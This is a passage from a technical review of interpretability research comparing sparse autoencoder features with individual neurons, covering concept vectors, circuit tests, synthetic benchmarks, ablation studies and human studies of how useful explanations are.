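Another approach is to count a concept as present only when several particular units are active together. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask which sets SAE units can pick out. For example, a unit that responds to tigers and cars can help identify tigers if a second unit responds to tigers but not cars.

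In an SAE with ReLU units, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove two results about such units, both of which use the convex hull of a set of points. This is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. Leaving aside points exactly on a boundary,

- one unit can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hulls of the examples and the other inputs do not overlap;
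- several units together can do so only if no other input lies in the convex hull of the concept's examples.

The difference shows in the earlier example of a layer with a single activation z, where tigers are at 1, lions at 2, zebras at 3 and cows at 4. No single unit can pick out lions, because there are other animals on both sides of them. Two units can, if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, since only lions activate both. But no number of units can pick out striped animals in this way, because any unit active for both tigers and zebras is also active for the lions between them.

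Combinations can also represent many more concepts than single units. With 100 units, there are 4,950 pairs, so up to 5,050 concepts could each have their own unit or pair. This is an upper limit because some pairs may never be active together and others may select the same inputs. The proofs show what suitable weights could do, but not that training finds them.

This argument also applies to ordinary ReLU neurons. They too have flat boundaries in the layer they receive their inputs from, so a group of polysemantic neurons could pick out a concept just as well as a group of SAE units. Comparing groups of SAE units with single neurons would therefore be unfair.

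### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI research organisation Transluce, compare groups of neurons directly with groups of SAE units. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place.

An MLP computes a long list of hidden activations, applying a non-linear function to each one, and then combines them into a shorter list of outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 outputs. The non-linear function gives the hidden neurons a privileged basis. The outputs are only weighted sums, so their axes have no special role, although earlier studies often used the outputs as the "neurons". Each hidden neuron adds a fixed direction to the output, multiplied by its activation. The hidden neurons therefore already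 work like an SAE's dictionary, with 3.5 times as many directions as the output has dimensions and no reconstruction error.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose each circuit and 40 others to test it. The test had four steps:

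1. Estimate how much each neuron or SAE unit contributes to the difference.
2. Keep the k units with the largest contributions and replace all others with their average activations.
3. Measure how much of the original difference remains.
4. Replace the chosen units instead, and check that the difference disappears.

Suppose the original difference is 4 and falls to 0 when averages replace everything. If a circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If replacing only the circuit leaves 0.2, the last step gives 0.2/4 = 0.05. Arora and colleagues call this ratio "completeness", but here the ideal value is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the behaviour.

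Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that gave similar results. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues first estimated contributions with integrated gradients, but switching to a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation closed the gap. With the new method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

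The design favoured the SAEs in one way, because their circuits could include the error term as a unit even though it has no readable meaning. Neurons have no error term. The study used ready-made SAEs of a single size, so others might do better. The behaviour is also simple, with sentences built from four templates, so the result may not hold for tasks that draw on many concepts at once.

The main limitation is that a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In a second study, Arora and colleagues traced how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that other researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder,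 and changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This shows that some neurons have a clear role, but the 234 neurons that the researchers didn't pick remain largely unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Developers could also train models whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), most of a language model's weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, and finding them doesn't require an SAE. However, making the weights sparser reduces the model's abilities. These results are also weak evidence about how readable the neurons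 of ordinary models are.

### What would decide between them

A fair comparison between SAE features and neurons has to limit how many of each can be used. Otherwise a layer's full set of neurons would always score best, because it is complete by definition. Kumar and Ahuja's test used five SAE concepts per class, so the appropriate comparison would be with the five most relevant channels for each class.

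The explanations should also be equally faithful to the model, with error terms counted as unexplained. Arora and colleagues came close to this comparison for language models, but they did not measure whether people understand 200 neurons more or less easily than 200 SAE units. People, or a language model that is not told which kind of unit it is describing, could judge both sets. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how much of each score comes from the input alone.

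If SAE units were clearly more readable than neurons at the same size and faithfulness, their reconstruction error could be acceptable. If the two were equally readable, neurons would be the better choice for MLPs, because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. This reasoning does not apply to the running total of activations passed between a language model's layers, which many SAEs decompose, including those of Leask and colleagues. Its axes have no special role, so single coordinates are a poor alternative to SAEs, and the choice is between SAEs and other ways of finding directions.

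## Experiments with planted and removed concepts

Nobody knows for certain which concepts an ordinary network uses, so comparisons of SAEs and neurons rely on indirect measures such as readability and reconstruction error. To get more direct evidence, researchers plant known concepts in the data, or record how the output changes when they remove a unit or add a direction.

### Synthetic images with known rules

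*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces Elements, a collection of synthetic images for testing concept vectors. Each image contains several objects, which vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. An object in Elements combines several concepts, such as "red", "striped" and "triangle", whereas each object in Yeh and colleagues' synthetic images stood for only one. The classes follow fixed rules. For example, an image belongs to the class "striped triangles" only if the stripes are on a triangle, so a network cannot be accurate without using both concepts.

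TCAV requires the user to choose a layer, and the result may depend on that choice. Nicolson and colleagues call the concept vectors v₁ and v₂ from two layers consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

f(z + v₁) = f(z) + v₂

Here f computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations, z. They prove that adding v₁ to z can change the later activations by the same v₂ for every input only if f is a weighted sum plus a constant, possibly with an added term that repeats each time z moves by v₁. Ordinary layers are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if only a ReLU lies between the two layers, raising a neuron from 2 to 3 raises the later activation by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 leaves the later activation at 0, so no single v₂ describes both changes.

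Exact consistency is a strict requirement, so it matters more whether a concept's TCAV scores show the same direction of influence in different layers. For the class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive influence in one layer of the Elements network and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. A cross is no evidence of a red square, so the positive score is misleading. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but seemed to have none in earlier ones, and nobody knows which layer's scores are correct.

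Layers conflict in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, when they split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet. Testing several layers would reveal these cases.

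### When red stands for triangle

To study concepts that occur together, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost identical.

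This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high scores. In the second, red had a high score too, although colour was not part of the rule. Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. They attribute red's high score to the similarity of the two vectors.

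Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but it might still have used it. In the second version, every red object is a triangle, so red is valid evidence and could raise the class score of an image the network would have classified correctly anyway. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the scores would distinguish the two explanations. A rule planted in the training data determines what an accurate network must use, but the network may use other features as well.

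The concept vectors of mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. The vector for "red" therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green", so a TCAV score for red may partly reflect how the other colours affect the class score.

### Concepts in one part of the image

A concept vector with one weight per neuron can also depend on position. Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels. If the vector's weights are (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, its length is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so only the network's sensitivity on the left affects the TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues recommend drawing a map of these lengths for every concept vector.

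The researchers deliberately made concept vectors that depend on position, using examples with stripes on only one side of the image. They tested a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while the same concepts on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. TCAV thus recovered the dependence on position that the researchers had planted. The same effect could mislead a user whose examples all happen to show the concept in the centre.

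Vectors for less clear-cut concepts were harder to obtain. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanomas in photographs of skin, then fitted concept vectors for features that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers for these features were only 50 to 65% accurate with random photographs as negative examples, and 60 to 75% accurate with photographs labelled as lacking the feature. Classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which might mislead the network, were 80 to 90% accurate. The tests on Elements therefore cover a favourable case, in which the network represents every concept clearly.

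### Changing the explanation without changing the network

A concept vector depends on its examples, so altering the examples can alter the explanation of an unchanged network. Suppose striped examples have average activations of (1, 0) and the other images (0, 0), and we take the difference between the averages as the concept vector. If the "zebra" weights are (3, −1), the derivative along this vector is 3. Altering the striped images so that their average becomes (0, 1) changes the derivative to −1, even though the network and the zebra photographs stay the same.

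Brown and Kvinge carried out this attack on TCAV in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They changed each pixel of an example by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes that moved the example's activations as close as possible to the average for a different set of images. They measured the average size of the derivative instead of how often it was positive.

Moving images of scaly textures towards unrelated images made scales appear much less important for several classes of snake. Moving pictures of corgis towards images of honeycombed textures raised the score of "corgi" for the class "honeycomb" in every layer tested. The attacker does not need access to the network under study. Striped images altered using an InceptionV1 also made a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer appear insensitive to stripes when they classified zebras.

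The attack only works if someone can tamper with the examples, so users can prevent it by collecting the examples themselves. But Brown and Kvinge found that adding random noise to the examples also changed the scores. This is a problem even without an attacker, because the example images may differ in quality from the photographs the network was trained on. The noise result is consistent with Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that two collections of labelled images gave nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept.

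### Recovering planted directions

Elements controls the images and the rules, but the network still learns its own directions. Some tests of SAEs control the directions too, by generating the activations directly. A program picks a set of directions, activates a few of them for each example and adds them up. The SAE receives only the sums and should find the original directions. Unlike the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, these tests involve no network, so they don't show which directions a network would use.

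Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 units and set it to use about 20 at once. When all directions were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, lets the number of active units vary between examples, and it closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

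In real data, some concepts are much rarer than others. Korznikov and colleagues ran a second test in which the most common directions were active in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAEs recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%. Almost all of the recovered directions were among the most common. An SAE can thus have a fairly low reconstruction error and still miss a rare concept that a researcher is looking for.

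*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the planted data more realistic. It used 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and arranged most of them in trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Some directions exclude each other, and others tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 units, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer units than the model has concepts.

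For each SAE unit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well its activity matched the presence of the closest planted direction. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the unit is active exactly when the direction is present. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers, which had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers, reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common directions, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

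Matching pursuit SAEs choose one direction at a time and subtract it before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but were among the worst at finding the directions, so ranking SAEs by reconstruction error would have favoured a design that was poor at finding them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the directions less well.

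Other work suggests that recovery is easier when very few directions are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines theory with synthetic tests and concludes that SAEs generally do not recover every direction unless the directions are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a training method called GBA recovers nearly all of 4,096 planted directions, but only three are active at a time.

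To compare these conditions roughly, suppose s random directions of equal strength are active in D dimensions. The dot product of the activations with an inactive direction should be zero, but overlaps between directions typically make it about √(s/D) times the value for an active direction.

| Test | Planted directions | Dimensions | Active at once | Typical false reading | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
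| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common directions | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% for top-k, almost none for three others |
| Korznikov and colleagues, rare and common directions | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 43% for top-k, 7–9% for three others |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Best average F1 about 0.88 |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 0.15 | Nearly all, with GBA |

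GBA's best result comes from the least crowded test, so it doesn't show that the method would succeed under the other conditions. But crowding cannot be the only factor, because top-k SAEs succeeded on the same data where three other designs failed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs assume that concepts are directions, and the benchmark's data is built to fit that assumption, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the planted data is no harder than real data in other respects. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly these overlap, so the benchmark may have too much or too little of either.

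Success at finding planted directions would be even harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that their data leave out curved concepts, among other things, and warn of "unknown unknowns" in real networks. An SAE that found every planted direction might still break up the loop of weekdays that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. It would also be unclear whether a real network's later layers use the directions the SAE finds.

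### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Removal tests can show whether a network's output depends on a channel, which a matching label cannot.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became. They compared this damage with the unit's selectivity for one class:

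selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely most on selective units by removing units and measuring the damage. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Removing selective channels from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well, which called into question the practice of studying such units to understand a network.

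They also found that batch normalisation made channels less selective and the network less sensitive to their removal. This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that fewer labelled concepts match channels in networks trained with batch normalisation.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals but measured the change in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

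Averaging accuracy over many classes hides this kind of damage. If accuracy on one of 365 equally common classes falls by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Averaging can also reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by 3 points. Overall accuracy falls by 2 points without A and by 3 points without B, so A ranks as less important even though one class depends on it heavily.

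The findings are therefore compatible. In the same AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less, but found that it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. The same pattern held, more weakly, for channels that closely matched a labelled concept in Network Dissection. This is some evidence that the labels describe information the network uses.

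For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone made at least one class lose over 10 points. Part of this may be chance, because at least one of 365 classes would usually lose points even if removal affected the predictions at random. But chance would not explain why the classes that lost the most matched what the channels responded to. Removing the waterfall channel also affected "fountain" and "hot spring", and removing a wheel channel from another AlexNet affected classes where wheels are important.

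Classes also depend on more than one channel. When Zhou and colleagues removed the channels that mattered most for a class one after another, its accuracy fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect, though this is an easy comparison because the most important channels were selected for the damage their removal caused. In 2020, Bau and colleagues also removed the units that mattered most for a class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

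### Editing and steering with SAE directions

Researchers have also used interventions to judge SAEs. One such test, RAVEL, checks whether changing SAE scores can alter one fact in a language model without disturbing others. For example, it encodes the activations for "Paris" and replaces some of the SAE scores with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on RAVEL.

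They compared it with SAEs that were partly random. One version kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, and it scored 0.73. Another kept its random directions fixed, so training could adjust only the encoder, and it still scored about 0.6. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than the first comparison suggests. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, training can still determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, so what those directions represented may have been far from random. Completely random directions did noticeably worse. RAVEL also learns which scores to replace, and with a dictionary of over 70,000 directions, this selection may find a useful combination even if few of the directions are meaningful.

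Some removal-based tests of SAEs have more basic faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined one called spurious correlation removal. The test trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then removes the SAE units most closely associated with the misleading attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin checked the test on planted data and included a perfect SAE, with the correct directions and exact scores. At the standard setting, which removes ten units, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 units, SAEs that had recovered the planted directions better tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one unit per direction, so most of the removed units represent something else.

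A second removal test, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with recovery of the planted directions at its standard setting (−0.03). When both tests removed 500 units from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, their scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. By contrast, sparse probing, which only observes whether a few SAE units can predict a concept, mostly had correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 with recovery. An intervention that hasn't been checked against a known answer can therefore be a worse measure than an observation.

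Steering tries to make a concept appear in a language model's text by adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes. Chanin reports that Wu and colleagues, in *AxBench* (2025), found that SAE directions steered less well than prompting, and less well than the difference between average activations with and without a concept. That difference is calculated the same way as a Pattern-CAV, so the result supports using difference vectors when labelled examples are available.

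This comparison of steering methods is less informative about which concepts the model uses. Computing the difference between averages requires labelled examples, whereas an SAE has to find its directions without them. Prompting can change the text without identifying any direction. If a vector steers well, the model responds to it, but the model may never produce the same change by itself.

### What to put in place of a removed unit

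Researchers usually remove a unit by setting its activation to zero, but zero may not mean that a concept is absent. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 in most photographs and 3 in photographs with wheels, because wheels suppress it. Setting the activation to zero moves it further in the direction of wheels instead of removing information about them. Hesse and colleagues' findings on suppressed channels suggest that such cases occur in trained image classifiers.

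A common remedy is to replace a unit's activation with its average instead of zero, as Arora and colleagues did when they tested circuits. But Morcos and colleagues found that the average damaged their networks more than zero did, so they used zero. This is probably because many units are inactive most of the time. If a unit's activation is 0 in 90% of photographs and 10 in the rest, its average is 1, a value it never has. Setting the activation to 1 adds a weak signal for the concept in most photographs, while setting it to 0 changes nothing in them.

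The altered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, even if each value is normal by itself. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, either 0 or 3. Setting the first to zero can produce the pair (0, 3), which never occurs naturally. The later layers were not trained on such pairs, so a large drop in accuracy might come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a concept.

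Taking the replacement value from another input, as RAVEL does, at least ensures that the network has produced that value before. But the result depends on which input is used, and the value may still combine unnaturally with the remaining activations. Another option is to make only small changes. When Nicolson and colleagues compared layers, they scaled down the vectors they added to keep the activations within the normal range. But a small change measures sensitivity, which may not predict what happens when the concept disappears completely.

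Researchers can also remove the concept from the image and let the network compute all its activations from the edited image. This avoids combinations of activations that no image could produce, but cutting out an object can leave traces that affect the prediction, as in the background experiments of Xiao and colleagues. This method also shows only that the network responds to the concept, not which neurons or directions are responsible.

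Removing a unit may do no damage because other units carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, can lead to such copies. If two channels detect wheels and the next layer uses whichever is more active, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both could ruin the prediction. Removing groups of units can reveal the copies, but there are too many groups to test them all, and larger removals take the activations further from normal.

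## What people understand from these explanations

Planted concepts and removal tests compare an explanation with the network, but they don't show whether the explanation helps the person who reads it. Studies with people measure several different abilities:

- Recognition is telling what a channel or direction responds to.
- Prediction is working out what the network will output for a new image.
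- Flaw-finding is noticing that the network relies on something it should ignore.

A person may recognise from example images that a channel responds to wheels without knowing whether it affects the "vehicle" score. Someone may also predict the output for most photographs because the network is usually right, without noticing that the network relies on roads.

Prediction studies therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, defines an explanation's usefulness as the share of outputs people predict correctly with it minus the share they predict correctly without it. If the shares are 70% and 60%, its usefulness is 10 percentage points. The review defines a similar difference for fixing a model's errors, which takes more than noticing them.

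### Recognising what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could recognize what activates a unit, using 767 units (channels or neurons) from nine image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images, one from each end of the range, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Over 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

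The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, even though larger networks have more units and may need less superposition, which might make them easier to read. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and participants did slightly worse with ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer. The study included enough units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so size may still have a smaller effect.

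If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 80% means they knew it only 60% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the remaining cases. They could also answer without naming a concept, by choosing the image that looked more like the strongly activating examples.

The task was also as easy as possible, since the two new images came from the extremes of the ImageNet training set. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, even at the 99th percentile of activations. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, it fell almost to chance. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, and the researchers take this as a sign that the less extreme images show the same behaviour. That is uncertain, because La Rosa and colleagues found channels whose labels changed between activation ranges. In either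 case, people learn little from the most activating images about what a moderate activation means.

### Replacing participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participants with a model of image similarity. For each of the two new images, a program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones, and it favours the image with the larger difference. A unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the correct image over 20 such tasks.

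These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in people's answers allows. The program also predicted which untested units would be easiest and hardest for 236 new participants.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Units in wider layers tended to score higher, which would be expected if width reduces superposition, but other differences between the layers may explain the higher scores.

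A ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The score was above chance even before training, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that SAE units can be readable in language models with random weights.

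The same program compared the original units of one GoogLeNet layer with units from two SAE designs and found no systematic difference. This is weak evidence against SAEs, because GoogLeNet's units were already unusually readable and the comparison involved no human participants. In AlexNet, participants found an order in image patches more easily along principal components than along neurons. These comparisons used different networks and tasks, so they don't establish a ranking of neurons, principal components and SAE directions.

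### Making subspace concepts easier to read

People struggle to understand the subspace concepts that MCD finds. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues attribute this partly to how MCD divides an image. MCD treats every position in a layer's grid as a separate patch. With a 7 by 7 grid, a concept's map consists of large blocks, and one block may contain half a wheel and part of the road. The concepts for a class also tend to look alike.

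Their version, HU-MCD, starts from segments that follow the outlines of objects:

1. The Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had marked, divides 400 photographs of a class into segments. HU-MCD uses the finest division but ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image.
2. The network processes each segment separately.
3. As in MCD, sparse subspace clustering groups the segments and PCA finds a subspace for each group. The number of groups is the average number of segments per photograph.

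The second step is difficult because image networks take a full rectangular picture as input. ACE enlarges each segment and fills the rest of the picture with a plain colour, but the network may respond to the colour or the changed size. HU-MCD instead passes a mask through the network along with the image, and each layer discards activations that come only from the hidden part.

This masking method, by Balasubramanian and Feizi, normally fills the area just outside a segment with averages of nearby visible pixels, which could blur away the shape of a tightly cut tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore include a narrow strip of the real surroundings in the first layer's input. They also slightly shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, because a background segment could otherwise reveal the outline of the missing object.

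A study with 41 people compared the methods. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. They chose the concept that the region belonged to, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described each of these in one or two words.

| Method | Correct concept chosen | Concepts recognised | Recognised and described differently from the others |
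|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but often couldn't tell them apart. For example, a class might have several concepts that all look like "fur". Participants' descriptions of the same concept were also most similar for HU-MCD.

The advantage may come from the segmentation model rather than from anything the classifier learned. People easily recognise wheels and heads that have been cleanly cut out of an image, and even an untrained network might group some of these segments by colour or shape. Running HU-MCD on an untrained network would show how much of the 70% depends on training.

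### What happened to completeness

HU-MCD keeps MCD's method of splitting a class score into concept contributions and a leftover. But the network processes each segment separately, so these parts add up to the score for that segment, which may differ from the score for the whole photograph. For example, a wheel segment and a road segment might score 3 and 1, while the photograph containing both scores 10.

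Grobrügge and colleagues illustrate HU-MCD with a class whose completeness score η is 0.66, but they don't compare this score with MCD's. They compare the methods by hiding or revealing concepts in order of importance and measuring the network's accuracy. HU-MCD did better than ACE and at least about as well as MCD. These results support HU-MCD's ranking of the concepts but don't show how complete the concepts are.

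Kumar and Ahuja's test is more informative about completeness. On that test, HU-MCD did better than MCD with five concepts per class but worse with longer lists. Better readability therefore did not visibly lower performance with short lists, though it may with longer ones.

### Predicting the network's decisions

*CRAFT* (2022), which introduced the method of that name, includes a study of how well people can predict a classifier's decisions, based on a benchmark by Colin, Fel and colleagues. Participants try to work out the rules behind the decisions and apply them to new images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the study, describes a condition in which participants saw the general concepts for a class but no maps of where these occurred in an image. The table gives participants' average accuracy over three sessions.

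| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias for participants to discover. Showing maps alongside the concepts raised scores by almost 10 points over concepts alone, so it helped people to know both what the network had detected and where. With leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart, CRAFT was only about a point better than the best heatmaps.

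The fox task tested whether people could understand complicated failures. No method clearly helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The concepts may have distracted them from clues they would otherwise have used. This is a serious limitation, because people often want an explanation when a network makes a puzzling mistake.

*CRAFT* reports these results as ratios, such as 94.5/61.6 = 1.53 for huskies and wolves. Ratios make tasks hard to compare, because the highest possible value depends on how well people do without help. For leaves, even perfect predictions would give a ratio of only 1.33.

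*CRAFT* separately tested how well people recognized concepts by having them look for the odd one out among five image crops, four of which came from the same concept. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts made this slightly easier, and the improvement was statistically significant for people without expertise in machine learning. Splitting can make concepts more coherent without helping people predict the model's output.

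### Finding a planted flaw

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people find a flaw. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the images. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Each group of 25 people used either CRP or one of four heatmap methods.

With CRP, participants were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered and 72.6% when it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to guessing.

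With every method, people found it harder to recognize a sound classifier than to spot the flawed one. This matters when flaws are rare. If 10 of 100 networks relied on the border, people using CRP would identify about 9 of them but would also wrongly suspect about 25 of the other 90. Most of the suspected networks would be sound, so each would need a further test, such as removing the border from the images.

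Participants rated CRP as the least clear method, although they did best with it. Those who used integrated gradients were the most confident but performed worst. Asking people whether an explanation is clear, or how confident they are, is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on a task.

Participants knew from the question to look for the border, so the study measured how well they could confirm a suspected flaw, not discover an unknown one. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have affected the results. Discovery methods might help with unexpected flaws. For example, HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", perhaps because people in the photographs were holding the frogs. However, Grobrügge and colleagues didn't test whether users would notice this concept or recognise it as a problem.

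### Readability at the expense of completeness

Longer lists of concepts can recover more of the output, but they give people more to learn, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people also miss more of the concepts present. In the HU-MCD example with an η of 0.66, four of the concepts have importances of 0.17, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05, so a reader who learns only these four has covered 0.44. The remaining concepts would raise this to 0.66, and the last 0.34 belongs to the leftover, which nobody can interpret.

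Subspaces shorten the list of concepts, but a reader who recognises "wheels" still doesn't know which wheels raise the class score. Showing every dimension of the subspace would make this clear, but it would also make the explanation long.

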